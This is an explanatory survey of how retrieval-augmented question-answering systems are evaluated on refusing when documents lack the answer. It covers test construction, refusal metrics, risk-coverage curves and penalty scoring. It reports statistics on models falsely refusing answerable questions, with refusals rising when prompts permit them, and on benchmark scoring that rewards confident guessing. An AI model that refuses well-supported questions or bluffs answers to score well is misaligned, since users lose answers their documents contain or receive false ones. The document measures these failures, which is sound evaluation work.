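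*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) introduces UAEval4RAG, a framework that automatically generates questions a document collection can't answer. It extracts key phrases from the collection and looks for recent news articles on the same subjects. A language model writes a question and answer from each article. The framework then searches the original collection with each question and keeps the question only if a model finds that none of the retrieved chunks answers it. The paper calls these questions "out-of-database".

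UAEval4RAG also generates five other kinds of request that a system should not simply answer:

- requests with missing details, such as "Is a pet allowed?" without a location
- requests with a false assumption, such as one for the opening date of a Disney resort in Georgia that does not exist
- nonsense
- requests for something the system cannot produce, such as a photo from a text-only system
- unsafe requests.

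Three of the researchers checked 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their intended category. But most of these categories are not about missing evidence, so an evaluator interested in sufficiency should report the out-of-database questions separately.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, tried to make such questions harder. They generated 3,048 questions, which they call CRUMQs, for two large collections, NeuCLIR and TREC RAG 2025. They gathered recent news articles and scientific papers on each collection's topics and split them into chunks. A language model then wrote questions from groups of two to six chunks, at least one of which came from outside the collection. A question was fully unanswerable if all its chunks came from outside, and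 partly unanswerable if some came from the collection, since the system could then find part of the evidence but would lack at least one key fact.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues used UAEval4RAG to generate 7,559 out-of-database questions for the same two collections, and tested systems that could search only the original documents. On a sample of those questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer 39% of the time, GPT-5 33% and GPT-4o 26%. On CRUMQs, the three models' rates were between 12% and 19%. These rates are high for questions that the collections supposedly could not answer.

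Liu and colleagues attribute the correct answers to knowledge from training, which is plausible because an article published last month may report a fact that has been public for years. But some answers may have been in the collection. The check covers only the ten chunks that a search returns for each question, so it can miss an answer elsewhere in a large collection. A system with a better retriever might then find the evidence and answer correctly, which the evaluator would record as a failure to refuse. Running the models without any documents would help separate the two explanations.

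The answerable questions in such a test usually come from a different source than the unanswerable ones. Peng and colleagues, for example, took answerable questions from existing sets such as TriviaQA and MuSiQue, and had a model write the out-of-database questions from recent news. The two groups can therefore differ in date, style and length as well as in whether the collection has the answer. If every question about a recent event is unanswerable, a system can do well by refusing whenever it sees a recent date. Peng and colleagues classify out-of-database questions as "easy" for models and requests with missing details as "hard".

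### Damaging a sufficient context

The smallest change is to edit the supporting passage itself. If the evaluator cuts the *Kestrel* passage off after "in May", it loses only the year and keeps the ferry, the route and most of the wording. Because the topic still matches the question, a model cannot use it to identify the context as insufficient.

Itai and colleagues made six test cases by editing the supporting documents of questions chosen at random from their 54. In three, the documents contradict each other. In the other three, a document breaks off partway, as can happen when a system splits a long definition or table into chunks. With only three cases of each type, a single response changes the result for that type by 33 percentage points, so the cases are more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring performance. RefusalBench, by Muhamed and colleagues, specifically tests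 refusal when the context is flawed.

A context can still be sufficient after an evaluator edits it to remove the answer. For example, the evaluator may delete the year 1987 everywhere, but if another passage says that the *Kestrel* celebrated its tenth anniversary on the route in 1997, a model can still work out when it started. The evaluator therefore has to check the whole context again after editing one passage. Contexts with contradictory passages need the same check, because the documents' dates may resolve the contradiction.

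Replacing the answer in a passage with a false one leaves the passage as sufficient as before, since the answer need not be true. If the edited passage says that the *Kestrel* started in 1978, an evaluator should not count it as an insufficient case. Chen, Lin and colleagues made such replacements by hand for 200 questions in RGB, to test whether models detect factual errors. The models generally followed the false documents. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents and 9% with them.

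Edits can also leave visible traces. A sentence that stops at "in May" is obviously incomplete, and a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees broken text. The evaluator could instead rewrite the sentence as "The *Kestrel* replaced the *Petrel* on the Skelder route", which omits the year without looking unfinished. Broken text is still worth testing if the deployed system produces it, but the evaluator should also include sufficient contexts with harmless breaks, so that a break doesn't always mean the model should refuse.

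### Why use the same question twice?

If the sufficient and insufficient groups contain different questions, a model that ignores the documents can appear to judge evidence well. For example, it might refuse every obscure question and answer every familiar one. If obscure questions make up 60% of the insufficient group and 10% of the sufficient group, its refusal rates will be 60% and 10%.

When a test set uses each question in both conditions, differences in topic, wording or difficulty cannot explain a difference in refusal rates. A model that ignored the documents would refuse both versions at the same rate. If a model refuses the *Kestrel* question when the year is missing from the documents and answers it when the year is present, the difference must come from the documents, or from chance if the model's responses vary between runs.

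Trivedi and colleagues score each question's sufficient and insufficient contexts as a pair. A model scores zero for the pair unless it correctly judges whether each context is sufficient. If it gets both right, its score depends on its answer to the answerable version. A model that always refuses or never refuses therefore scores zero, and one that guesses independently on each context would get both judgements right a quarter of the time. If each context were scored separately, all three strategies would be right about half the time.

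Pairs also make it easier to handle questions that a model can answer from training. An evaluator can drop both versions of any question the model answers correctly without documents, and the remaining sufficient and insufficient cases still contain the same questions. If the two groups had different questions to begin with, removing the known ones could make them even less alike.

Paired contexts can still contain clues about which version is sufficient. If every insufficient context is shorter, or ends in a broken sentence, a model can tell the versions apart without comparing the text with the question. Trivedi and colleagues test for such clues with a model that is given only the context. If it could separate sufficient from insufficient contexts much better than chance, the construction would have left a clue. They also train a model that is given only the question, which can't tell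 the two versions in a matched pair apart because their questions are identical.

Such checks matter when the sufficient and insufficient cases come from different sources, as they do in *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested models on 736 examples, of which 128 call for a refusal. Those 128 come from an existing resource called Trust-Align, while most of the answerable examples use documents that the researchers retrieved from the web. After they trained models to assess each document before responding, a combined score for refusals (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83.

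The training data also included refusal examples from Trust-Align, though not the ones used for testing. Some of the gain may come from the models learning to recognise the style of Trust-Align's questions or documents. Style is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because models trained only on the final responses did worse under the shortest prompt than those trained on the full assessments, although style could have helped both. Testing the models on answerable and unanswerable versions of the same Trust-Align questions would show how much style contributed.

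### How many cases should be insufficient?

Evaluators who build insufficient cases themselves also decide how many to include. The share of insufficient cases varies widely, as the table shows. The counts in the first three rows follow from the results of Joren and colleagues.

| Test set | Source of the insufficient cases | Sufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA sample | Labels on supplied web pages | 350 | 102 | 23% |
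| HotpotQA sample | Labels after a search | 231 | 269 | 54% |
| MuSiQue sample | Labels on supplied paragraphs | 223 | 277 | 55% |
| MuSiQue with contrast questions | Evidence replaced | 24,814 | 24,814 | 50% |
| LIT-RAGBench | Evidence removed or edited | 54 | 60 | 53% |
| Test set of Mishra and colleagues | Refusal examples from Trust-Align | 608 | 128 | 17% |

Only the HotpotQA share is measured on actual search results, and it still depends on the choice of questions and the judge's accuracy. The share in MuSiQue's paired version is 50% because every question has one counterpart with insufficient evidence. Mishra and colleagues state that they do not claim their mix reflects how common each case is in practice.

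The share of insufficient cases affects any score that combines both kinds of case. For example, a hypothetical model A correctly answers 80% of questions with sufficient contexts and refuses 60% of those with insufficient ones, while model B correctly answers 65% and refuses 90%. If 17% of cases are insufficient, as in the test by Mishra and colleagues, model A responds as intended in about 77% of cases and model B in 69%. With LIT-RAGBench's 53%, model B scores higher, by 78% to 69%. A ranking by combined score therefore holds only for a particular mix of cases. If evaluators report the two kinds of case separately, readers can recalculate the score for the mix they expect in their own systems.

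## How are correct and mistaken refusals scored?

All the common refusal scores are calculated from the same six counts, which an evaluator gets by labelling every context and sorting every response. The table gives invented results for a model given 200 questions.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | 90 | 12 | 18 | 120 |
| Insufficient context | 8 | 20 | 52 | 80 |

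### The basic rates

Three rates describe what the model did in one row of the table, and a fourth combines the rows:

- Correct refusal rate = refusals on insufficient contexts ÷ all insufficient contexts = 52 ÷ 80 = 65%
- Missed refusal rate = answers on insufficient contexts ÷ all insufficient contexts = 28 ÷ 80 = 35%
- False refusal rate = refusals on sufficient contexts ÷ all sufficient contexts = 18 ÷ 120 = 15%
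- Overall refusal rate = all refusals ÷ all questions = 70 ÷ 200 = 35%

The first two rates add up to 100% because the model either refuses or answers. Neither the overall rate nor the raw count of refusals shows how many refusals were justified.

Many papers treat refusal as a detection task and report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of refusals that were justified, and recall is another name for the correct refusal rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

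- Precision = 52 ÷ 70 = 74%
- Recall = 52 ÷ 80 = 65%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.69

F1 doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct. It would still be 0.69 if all 102 answers on sufficient contexts were wrong.

Like other combined scores, F1 also depends on the mix of cases. A model that refuses everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of insufficient contexts. Its F1 is 0.57 when 40% of contexts are insufficient, as here, and would be 0.89 if 80% were. The example model would score only 0.77 at 80% if its refusal rates stayed the same. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for always refusing on the same test.

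### Refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench* (2025) requires a model to explain its refusal. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues took questions that leading models could answer and edited the question or the context to introduce one of six defects, such as a contradiction, missing information or a false assumption. Each defect has its own refusal code, and "refusal accuracy" is the share of unanswerable cases in which the model refuses with the right code.

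Suppose the example model gives the right code in 39 of its 52 justified refusals. Its correct refusal rate is still 65%, but its refusal accuracy is 39 ÷ 80, or 49%. The Calibrated Refusal Score averages refusal accuracy with answer accuracy, the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly. The example model answers 90 of 120 correctly, or 75%, so its combined score is 62%. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

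The reason for a refusal matters if the system acts on it. For example, it might search again if information is missing, or ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. But the categories overlap. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is about the average salary of employees, and the context includes the salaries of only two out of fifty. "Missing information" seems to fit, but the correct code is the one for a mismatch in level of detail. Models often choose "missing information" when another code applies, so low refusal accuracy may partly reflect disagreement about labels.

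The "answerable" cases in RefusalBench also contain a mild version of one of the defects, which a competent model should be able to resolve. A false refusal rate measured on them will therefore probably be higher than one measured on ordinary sufficient contexts.

Terms can change meaning even within a paper. Muhamed and colleagues define the correct refusal rate as it is defined here, but in a later breakdown of all responses they use "correct refusal" only for refusals with the right code. They also report that GPT-4o missed 4.3% of necessary refusals in the single-passage version of the test, which implies a correct refusal rate of 95.7%. But they give 88.4% in one place as the share of unanswerable questions it refused, and in another as its refusal rate over all responses. Readers need the underlying counts to compare such figures with another study's.

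### Refusals on questions the model can answer

A refusal on sufficient context does less harm if the model would have answered wrongly anyway. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* applies this idea in GRAB-RAG, a test that gives three small models the same questions with different contexts. The test first identifies the questions that each model answers correctly when all five passages are gold and the prompt permits refusal. The "false abstention cost" is the share of those questions that the model refuses under another condition, such as a different prompt or a context with distracting passages.

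Suppose the model in the 200-question example could correctly answer 100 of the 120 sufficient cases when given the best evidence, and 10 of its 18 false refusals were among those 100. Its false abstention cost would be 10%, compared with a false refusal rate of 15%.

The gap can be larger in practice. When GRAB-RAG mixed distractors with the gold passages, the models refused 21.0% of questions on average, but the false abstention cost was 8.7%. With gold passages only, they refused 20.7%, and the cost was necessarily zero, because it counts only questions the models answered correctly in these same responses.

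This measure is useful for comparing two prompts on one model, since the set of questions stays the same. It is less suitable for comparing models, because a model that misreads many good contexts is judged on fewer questions, and its refusals on the rest don't count against it. Those refusals still leave users without an answer that their documents contain, so the ordinary false refusal rate should be reported too.

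### Grounded refusals in Trust-Score

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, combine refusals with answers and citations in a measure called Trust-Score. (The Trust-Align data used by Mishra and colleagues come from the same work.) Its refusal component, "grounded refusals", is the average of two F1 scores. One is the F1 for refusing, 0.69 in the example. The other is the F1 for deciding to answer:

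- Precision = answers on sufficient contexts ÷ all answers = 102 ÷ 130 = 78%
- Recall = answers on sufficient contexts ÷ all sufficient contexts = 102 ÷ 120 = 85%
- F1 for answering = 0.82

The average is 0.75. The second F1 gives the model credit for answering when it should, which the first leaves out. But it still counts the 12 wrong answers as successes, because it scores only the decision to answer.

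Averaging the two scores does not remove the effect of the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues report grounded-refusal scores for models that refused either every question or none, neither of which involves reading the documents. On the ASQA question set, where 64% of questions are answerable, a model that refused every question scored 26.28 out of 100, and models that refused none scored 39.15. On ELI5, where only 21% are answerable, the order reverses, with 44.23 for refusing every question and 17.15 for refusing none.

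Trust-Score is the average of grounded refusals, answer correctness and citation quality. A model that refuses everything scores zero on the last two, so its Trust-Score on ASQA is 8.76. However, citation quality is averaged over only the questions that the model answers. One version of Llama 3 answered about 14 of the 948 ASQA questions and cited its sources well in those answers. That gave it 86.50 for citation quality and a Trust-Score of 39.36, although it refused almost every question.

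### What do always refusing and never refusing earn?

The next table gives the scores for the example model and the two constant strategies on the same 120 sufficient and 80 insufficient cases. It uses the same assumptions as above about refusal codes and which questions the model can answer.

| Score | Example model | Always refuses | Never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal rate | 65% | 100% | 0% |
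| Missed refusal rate | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| False refusal rate | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall refusal rate | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| F1 for refusing | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Refusal accuracy (RefusalBench) | 49% | At most 100% | 0% |
| Calibrated Refusal Score | 62% | At most 50% | At most 50% |
| False abstention cost (GRAB-RAG) | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Grounded refusals (Trust-Score) | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

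A model that always refuses gets a perfect correct refusal rate, and one that always answers gets a perfect false refusal rate of zero, so a paper that reports only one of these rates can make a useless model look excellent. Reporting both rates exposes both strategies.

An evaluator who needs a single number for the decision to refuse can simply average the correct refusal rate and the share of sufficient cases that the model does not refuse. The example model scores 75% on this measure, and a model that always refuses or never refuses scores 50%, whatever the mix of cases. The Calibrated Refusal Score also does not depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable cases. It is stricter, since a model that always refuses reaches 50% only if it gives the right code every time. If that model always gives the same code and the six defects are equally common, it scores about 8%.

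### Does a correct answer without evidence count as a success?

The example model answered eight questions correctly despite insufficient context. Joren and colleagues count such answers as correct, but GRAB-RAG counts any answer as a failure when the evidence is missing or misleading. For misleading contexts, where an edited passage supports a wrong answer, GRAB-RAG states explicitly that even an answer matching the reference fails, because the benchmark tests whether models detect unreliable context.

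The choice changes several results for the same 200 responses.

| Measure | Unsupported correct answers count as successes | They count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on insufficient contexts | 20 of 80 (25%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Acceptable responses overall | 150 of 200 (75%) | 142 of 200 (71%) |
| F1 for refusing | 0.73 | 0.69 |

For the F1 of 0.73, the eight questions are removed from the cases that call for a refusal, which leaves 72.

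The choice can also reverse the ranking of two models. On the 52 insufficient contexts in the hand-labelled set of Joren and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 12 correct and 8 wrong answers, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, gave 4 correct and 10 wrong. GPT-4o did slightly better if only wrong answers count as failures, with 8 to Gemini's 10, but Gemini did better if every answer counts as a failure, with 14 to GPT-4o's 20.

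The argument for counting these answers as correct is that a correct answer is usually more useful to the user than a refusal. A system that refused whenever the documents were insufficient would give far fewer correct answers. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered 59.5% of the HotpotQA questions whose contexts were labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against using the sufficiency label alone to decide when a system should refuse.

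The documents may also have contributed to an answer without fully supporting it. Joren and colleagues excluded the questions that models could answer without documents, and found that models still answered many of the remaining questions correctly when the context was insufficient. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. A model that knows the series can supply the role, but it might not have been able to answer without the cast list. The MuSiQue results also suggest that some contexts labelled insufficient are actually sufficient, in which case the strict rule penalises a model for reading them correctly.

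One argument against giving credit for correct answers on insufficient contexts is that the test is meant to measure whether a model notices missing evidence. A model that remembers more facts will give more correct answers on these contexts, even if it is no better at noticing that evidence is missing. Other correct answers will be lucky guesses. In both cases, a user who wants to check the answer will find nothing in the documents to support it.

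Trust-Score measures answers only against the facts that the documents support, and gives no credit for the rest. Song and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons between models fairer. If the documents support only half of the facts in a reference answer, a model that keeps to the documents can state at most half of them, while one that also uses its memory can state them all. They accept that using a model's own knowledge is desirable in many applications, but they study the case in which every claim must come from the documents.

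In their main prompt, Joren and colleagues tell the model to answer "using only the provided search results". A model that answers from memory breaks this instruction but still gets credit if the answer is right. An evaluator who wants to credit such answers should use a prompt that allows them.

Scoring also differs for misleading contexts. A passage edited to support a wrong answer is still sufficient under the definition used here, so refusing would be a false refusal, but GRAB-RAG counts refusal as the only correct response. Repeating the passage's answer would be wrong under both schemes. Under the definition used here, the model would be correct only if it gave the true answer despite the passage, which GRAB-RAG counts as a failure.

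The strict count better measures whether a model recognises missing evidence, while the lenient count better reflects how often users get a wrong answer. Evaluators can avoid choosing between them by reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals on insufficient contexts separately. GRAB-RAG similarly reports, as a separate figure, how often models gave the true answer despite a misleading passage. This happened in only 4.3% of the models' 2,350 answers, so the scoring rule makes little difference to its results.

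### How does an evaluator recognise a refusal?

All these scores depend on identifying refusals correctly. The simplest method is to tell the model to use a fixed phrase, such as "I don't know", and search for it. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it misses refusals worded differently. If the model writes "The timetable gives no start date for the *Kestrel*", the evaluator records an answer. The evaluator can also record an answer as a refusal if it contains the phrase, as in "I don't know the exact date, but it was 1987".

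RefusalBench instead asks models to refuse with a code, and a language model judge classifies the response. The judge is told to look for a code even when other text surrounds it. A refusal that includes an explanation can therefore still be counted, but so may a response that contains both a code and an answer.

GRAB-RAG requires every response to begin with a status field called "decision", which can only be "answer" or "abstain", followed by fields for the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. The software prevents the model from producing any other format, so the evaluator never has to interpret a vague sentence. The fields can still contradict each other, since a model can choose "abstain" and then fill in an answer, or choose "answer" and write "not stated".

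The format may also affect the decision, because "decision" comes first and the model has to commit before it writes any reasoning. One of the GRAB-RAG prompts asks the model to reason step by step about whether the context is sufficient before deciding, but the format leaves no room to write that reasoning first. This might help explain why that prompt changed the results so little.

A language model can judge free-text responses. Joren and colleagues first checked whether each response matched a reference answer, then had a language model label the rest "perfect", "acceptable", "incorrect" or "missing", where "missing" covers "I don't know" and similar replies. The judge can accept answers that string matching would reject, such as "August 13, 1896" when the reference is "13 August 1896". When the HotpotQA context was insufficient, string matching found a reference answer in 46.1% of GPT-4o's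 responses, while the judge-based method counted 59.5% as correct. The measured number of unsupported correct answers therefore depends heavily on the scoring method.

### Hedged and partial answers

A response such as "The documents do not say, but the *Kestrel* probably started in 1987" is a partial abstention, which has to count as either a refusal or an answer unless it has its own category. The model makes that choice if its output includes a status field. If a judge classifies the response instead, the result can depend on the order of the checks. A judge that looks for the reference answer first and finds "1987" may mark the response correct before checking whether it was a refusal.

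Suppose 10 of the example model's 52 justified refusals and 6 of its 18 false refusals included a guess of this kind. If the evaluator counts all 16 as answers, the correct refusal rate falls from 65% to 52.5%, the false refusal rate from 15% to 10%, and F1 from 0.69 to 0.63, even though the model's responses are the same. A separate category for hedged responses would let readers see how much the scores depend on this choice.

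A context may support only part of what a question asks. For example, a question may ask when the *Kestrel* started running and how many passengers it carries, while the context gives only the number of passengers. Joren and colleagues would call this context insufficient because it lacks some of the necessary information. Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the documents support at least one of the facts in the reference answer. A complete refusal is correct under the first rule but mistaken under the second. The most helpful response would give the number of passengers and say that the start date is missing. This response would get full marks for correctness under Trust-Score, which leaves unsupported facts out of the calculation.

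Graders also differ in how much of an answer must be correct. Joren and colleagues' "acceptable" label includes partially correct answers. RefusalBench's judge scores short answers from 1 to 5 and gives 3 to relevant answers that contain mistakes, but an answer needs at least 4 to pass. A partially correct answer could therefore pass in the first study and fail in the second.

### Permission to refuse

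Models refuse more often when the prompt explicitly allows it. GRAB-RAG compared a basic prompt with the same prompt plus an instruction to choose "abstain" if the context did not contain enough information. The instruction reduced the missed refusal rate of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 26.7% to 1.0% on Natural Questions when the evidence was missing. The basic prompt already listed "abstain" as a possible value of the decision field, so the difference might have been larger against a prompt that never mentioned refusal.

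The extra sentence also made the models refuse more often when they had good evidence. With gold passages only, the average refusal rate across the three models and two question sets rose from 8.3% to 20.7%. In 378 cases, a model refused after having answered under the basic prompt. About 205 of those earlier answers had been wrong, so refusing avoided an error, but about 173 had been correct.

The prompts in other studies differ just as much. In their main prompt, Joren and colleagues don't mention refusal and require the response to end with "The answer is:" and the answer. They instruct Mistral, a smaller model that they also fine-tuned, to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Refusal rates from these two prompts are not directly comparable. The RefusalBench prompt describes each reason for refusing, with an example.

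GPT-4o refused 3 of 63 questions with sufficient context (5%) in Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled set, but 62.8% of the answerable questions in RefusalBench's single-passage test. Some of the gap must come from the mild defects RefusalBench adds to its answerable cases. The different prompts probably account for some of it too, but measuring their effect would require running both on the same contexts.

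## What does selective accuracy measure, and how does it trade against coverage?

Refusal rates describe a system at one setting. Many systems also attach a confidence score to each answer, and whoever runs the system can choose how high the score must be before the user sees the answer. A stricter setting means more refusals and, if the scores are informative, a smaller share of wrong answers. Two measures describe this trade-off:

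- Coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions
- Selective accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Selective risk is the share of answers that are wrong, so it equals 100% minus selective accuracy. The model in the 200-question example answered 130 questions, 98 of them correctly, which gives coverage of 65% and selective accuracy of 75%.

Neither selective accuracy nor coverage takes into account whether the context was sufficient. Refusing a question raises selective accuracy if the model would have answered wrongly, even when the documents contained the right answer. An evaluator also needs the correct and false refusal rates to find out whether a model refuses when evidence is missing.

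### Ten questions ranked by confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident. The sorted answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold includes more of these answers, starting from the top.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
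|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 5 | 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 100% | 6 | 4 | 60% | 40% |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Risk usually rises with coverage, but not at every step. Here it decreases as coverage rises from 40% to 60%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both right.

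The same model can have a selective accuracy of 100% or 60% depending on how many questions it answers, so the figure means little without the coverage. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of biomedical questions with conflicting documents, reports the two together because a small difference in accuracy could simply mean that one method answered more questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which tests a prompt that makes a model check the support for its answer before giving it, also treats neither measure as sufficient alone.

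These measures come from research on classification with a reject option, in which a classifier may decline to classify an input. Chow published early work on the subject in 1957 and derived an optimal rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the aim of Chow's cost-based version as minimising the expected loss.

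In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) defined coverage and risk for selective classifiers and studied which combinations of the two are achievable. A classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input. They proved that for some data distributions, a learner that must never make a mistake has to reject everything, even when it is learning a simple linear classifier.

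*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to image recognition, comparing two confidence scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, ranking images by the network's highest output probability gave an error rate of about 10%, while ranking them by how much its output varied across repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off gave over 20%. Since coverage was the same, the difference came from how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones.

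### The area under the curve

To compare whole curves, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For the ten questions, the AURC is 0.201, the average of the selective risks after one answer, two answers and so on up to ten. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning from supplied evidence, instead joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. It also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is easier to interpret for someone planning to run a system near those levels.

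The area penalises confident mistakes most. In the example, the wrong answer in fourth place counts towards the risk at every coverage from 40% upwards and adds 0.110 to the area, while the one in tenth place adds only 0.010. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) express the area in general as a weighted average of errors, with more weight on the more confident ones.

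AURC also depends on overall accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns confidence at random has an expected AURC of 0.20, about the same as the example model, which is right 60% of the time but ranks its answers fairly well. To separate ranking quality from accuracy, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts the area for the best possible ranking, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. For the example model's ten answers, that minimum is 0.113, so the excess is 0.088. For ten answers of which eight are right, the minimum is 0.031, so the model with random confidence has an expected excess of about 0.17.

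Tied confidence scores limit which levels of coverage are possible. If a model gives its first five answers a confidence of 100%, no threshold can separate them, so the lowest coverage available (apart from refusing everything) is 50%. The model can then no longer achieve the 100% accuracy at 30% coverage. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that an existing AURC program ranked tied answers in effect at random, which added considerable noise. Another program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest available coverage, which favoured methods that gave many answers the same top score.

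### How confident should a model be before it answers?

The curve shows which combinations of coverage and accuracy are available, but choosing between them requires a view on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

p − c × (1 − p)

A refusal earns 0, so answering is better when p is greater than c × (1 − p). Rearranged, the rule is to answer if:

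p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 80% if it loses 4 and 90% if it loses 9. If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. The table applies three penalties to the ten questions.

| Questions answered | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | −10 |

The threshold applies to each question separately, not to the average. With a penalty of 4, answering six questions scores worse than answering three, even though the selective accuracy of 83% is above the 80% threshold, because only two of the three extra answers (67%) are correct. A selective accuracy above the threshold shows only that the answers together score better than refusing every question.

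The rule also assumes that confidence scores are accurate as probabilities. Under a penalty of 4, a model that gives 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time will answer questions it should refuse. A risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a model can have a good curve and still use a poor threshold. An operator can correct for this by using questions with known answers to choose the threshold.

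### Benchmarks that reward guessing

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty of this kind in a RAG benchmark of 4,409 questions. A perfect answer scores 1, an acceptable one with minor errors 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1, and the benchmark calls the average score truthfulness. In automatic grading, perfect and acceptable answers both score 1, so c is 1 and the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In human grading, an acceptable answer gains only half a point, so a model that can do no better should answer only if its answer is more than 67% likely to be acceptable.

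In the benchmark's simplest task, a system receives up to five web pages per question. The researchers estimate that the top five contain the necessary facts for about 69% of questions, so systems often have good reason to refuse. But the score does not depend on whether the pages for a given question were sufficient, so a correct guess from memory receives full credit. The "missing" category also includes technical failures and requests for clarification, so a crash scores the same as a refusal due to absent evidence.

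Most benchmarks do not penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring is one reason models keep giving plausible but false answers. Developers select and adjust models to score well, and a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that refuses to answer. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, but it was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often refused to answer.

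Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models refused more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

They also tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and refuses if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both wrong and right answers, so it lowered accuracy. When the prompt stated the penalty, the precaution improved the scores of all four models. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of refusing.)

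*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied penalties when scoring three commercial RAG products. Each product answered 1,000 questions three times from the same document collection. The researchers, who work for CustomGPT.ai, the maker of one of the products, did not give the products the scoring rule.

| Product | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 4 | Score if c = 9 |
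|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.7% | 98.0% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 99.8% | 97.0% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 88.9% | 97.5% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The products have nearly the same selective accuracy, but their refusal rates range from 0.2% to 11.1%. The Gemini product drops from second to third place as the penalty rises, which Do Rosario and colleagues attribute to its policy of almost never refusing.

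That change in ranking depends not only on the size of the penalty but also on whether true answers without supporting evidence count as correct. The collection lacked the answer to 18 questions, and the researchers counted every answer to them as wrong, even if it was true. If the true answers counted as correct, the Gemini product would lead CustomGPT.ai by 0.698 to 0.665 at a penalty of 9, and OpenAI's product by 0.938 to 0.929 at a penalty of 1.

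### Combining confidence with a sufficiency label

A confidence score and a sufficiency label carry different information. The model may be confident about something it misremembers, and it may be unsure how to interpret documents that do contain the answer. Joren and colleagues combine the two in a method they call selective generation, which has four steps:

1. The system estimates the model's confidence. For open models, it samples 20 answers to the question and asks the model five times whether the answer is correct. For proprietary models, where so many calls would be expensive, it asks once for the two most likely answers with their probabilities and keeps the likelier one.
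2. FLAMe, the smaller judge, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past examples, combines the confidence and the label to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system shows the answer if the prediction is favourable enough and refuses otherwise. Moving this threshold trades coverage against selective accuracy.

To illustrate the formula with invented weights, suppose the log-odds that an answer is right (the logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) are −2 + 4 × confidence, plus 1 if the context is sufficient. An operator who wants at least an 80% chance of a right answer would then let the system answer only when its confidence is at least about 0.60 with sufficient context, or about 0.85 with insufficient context.

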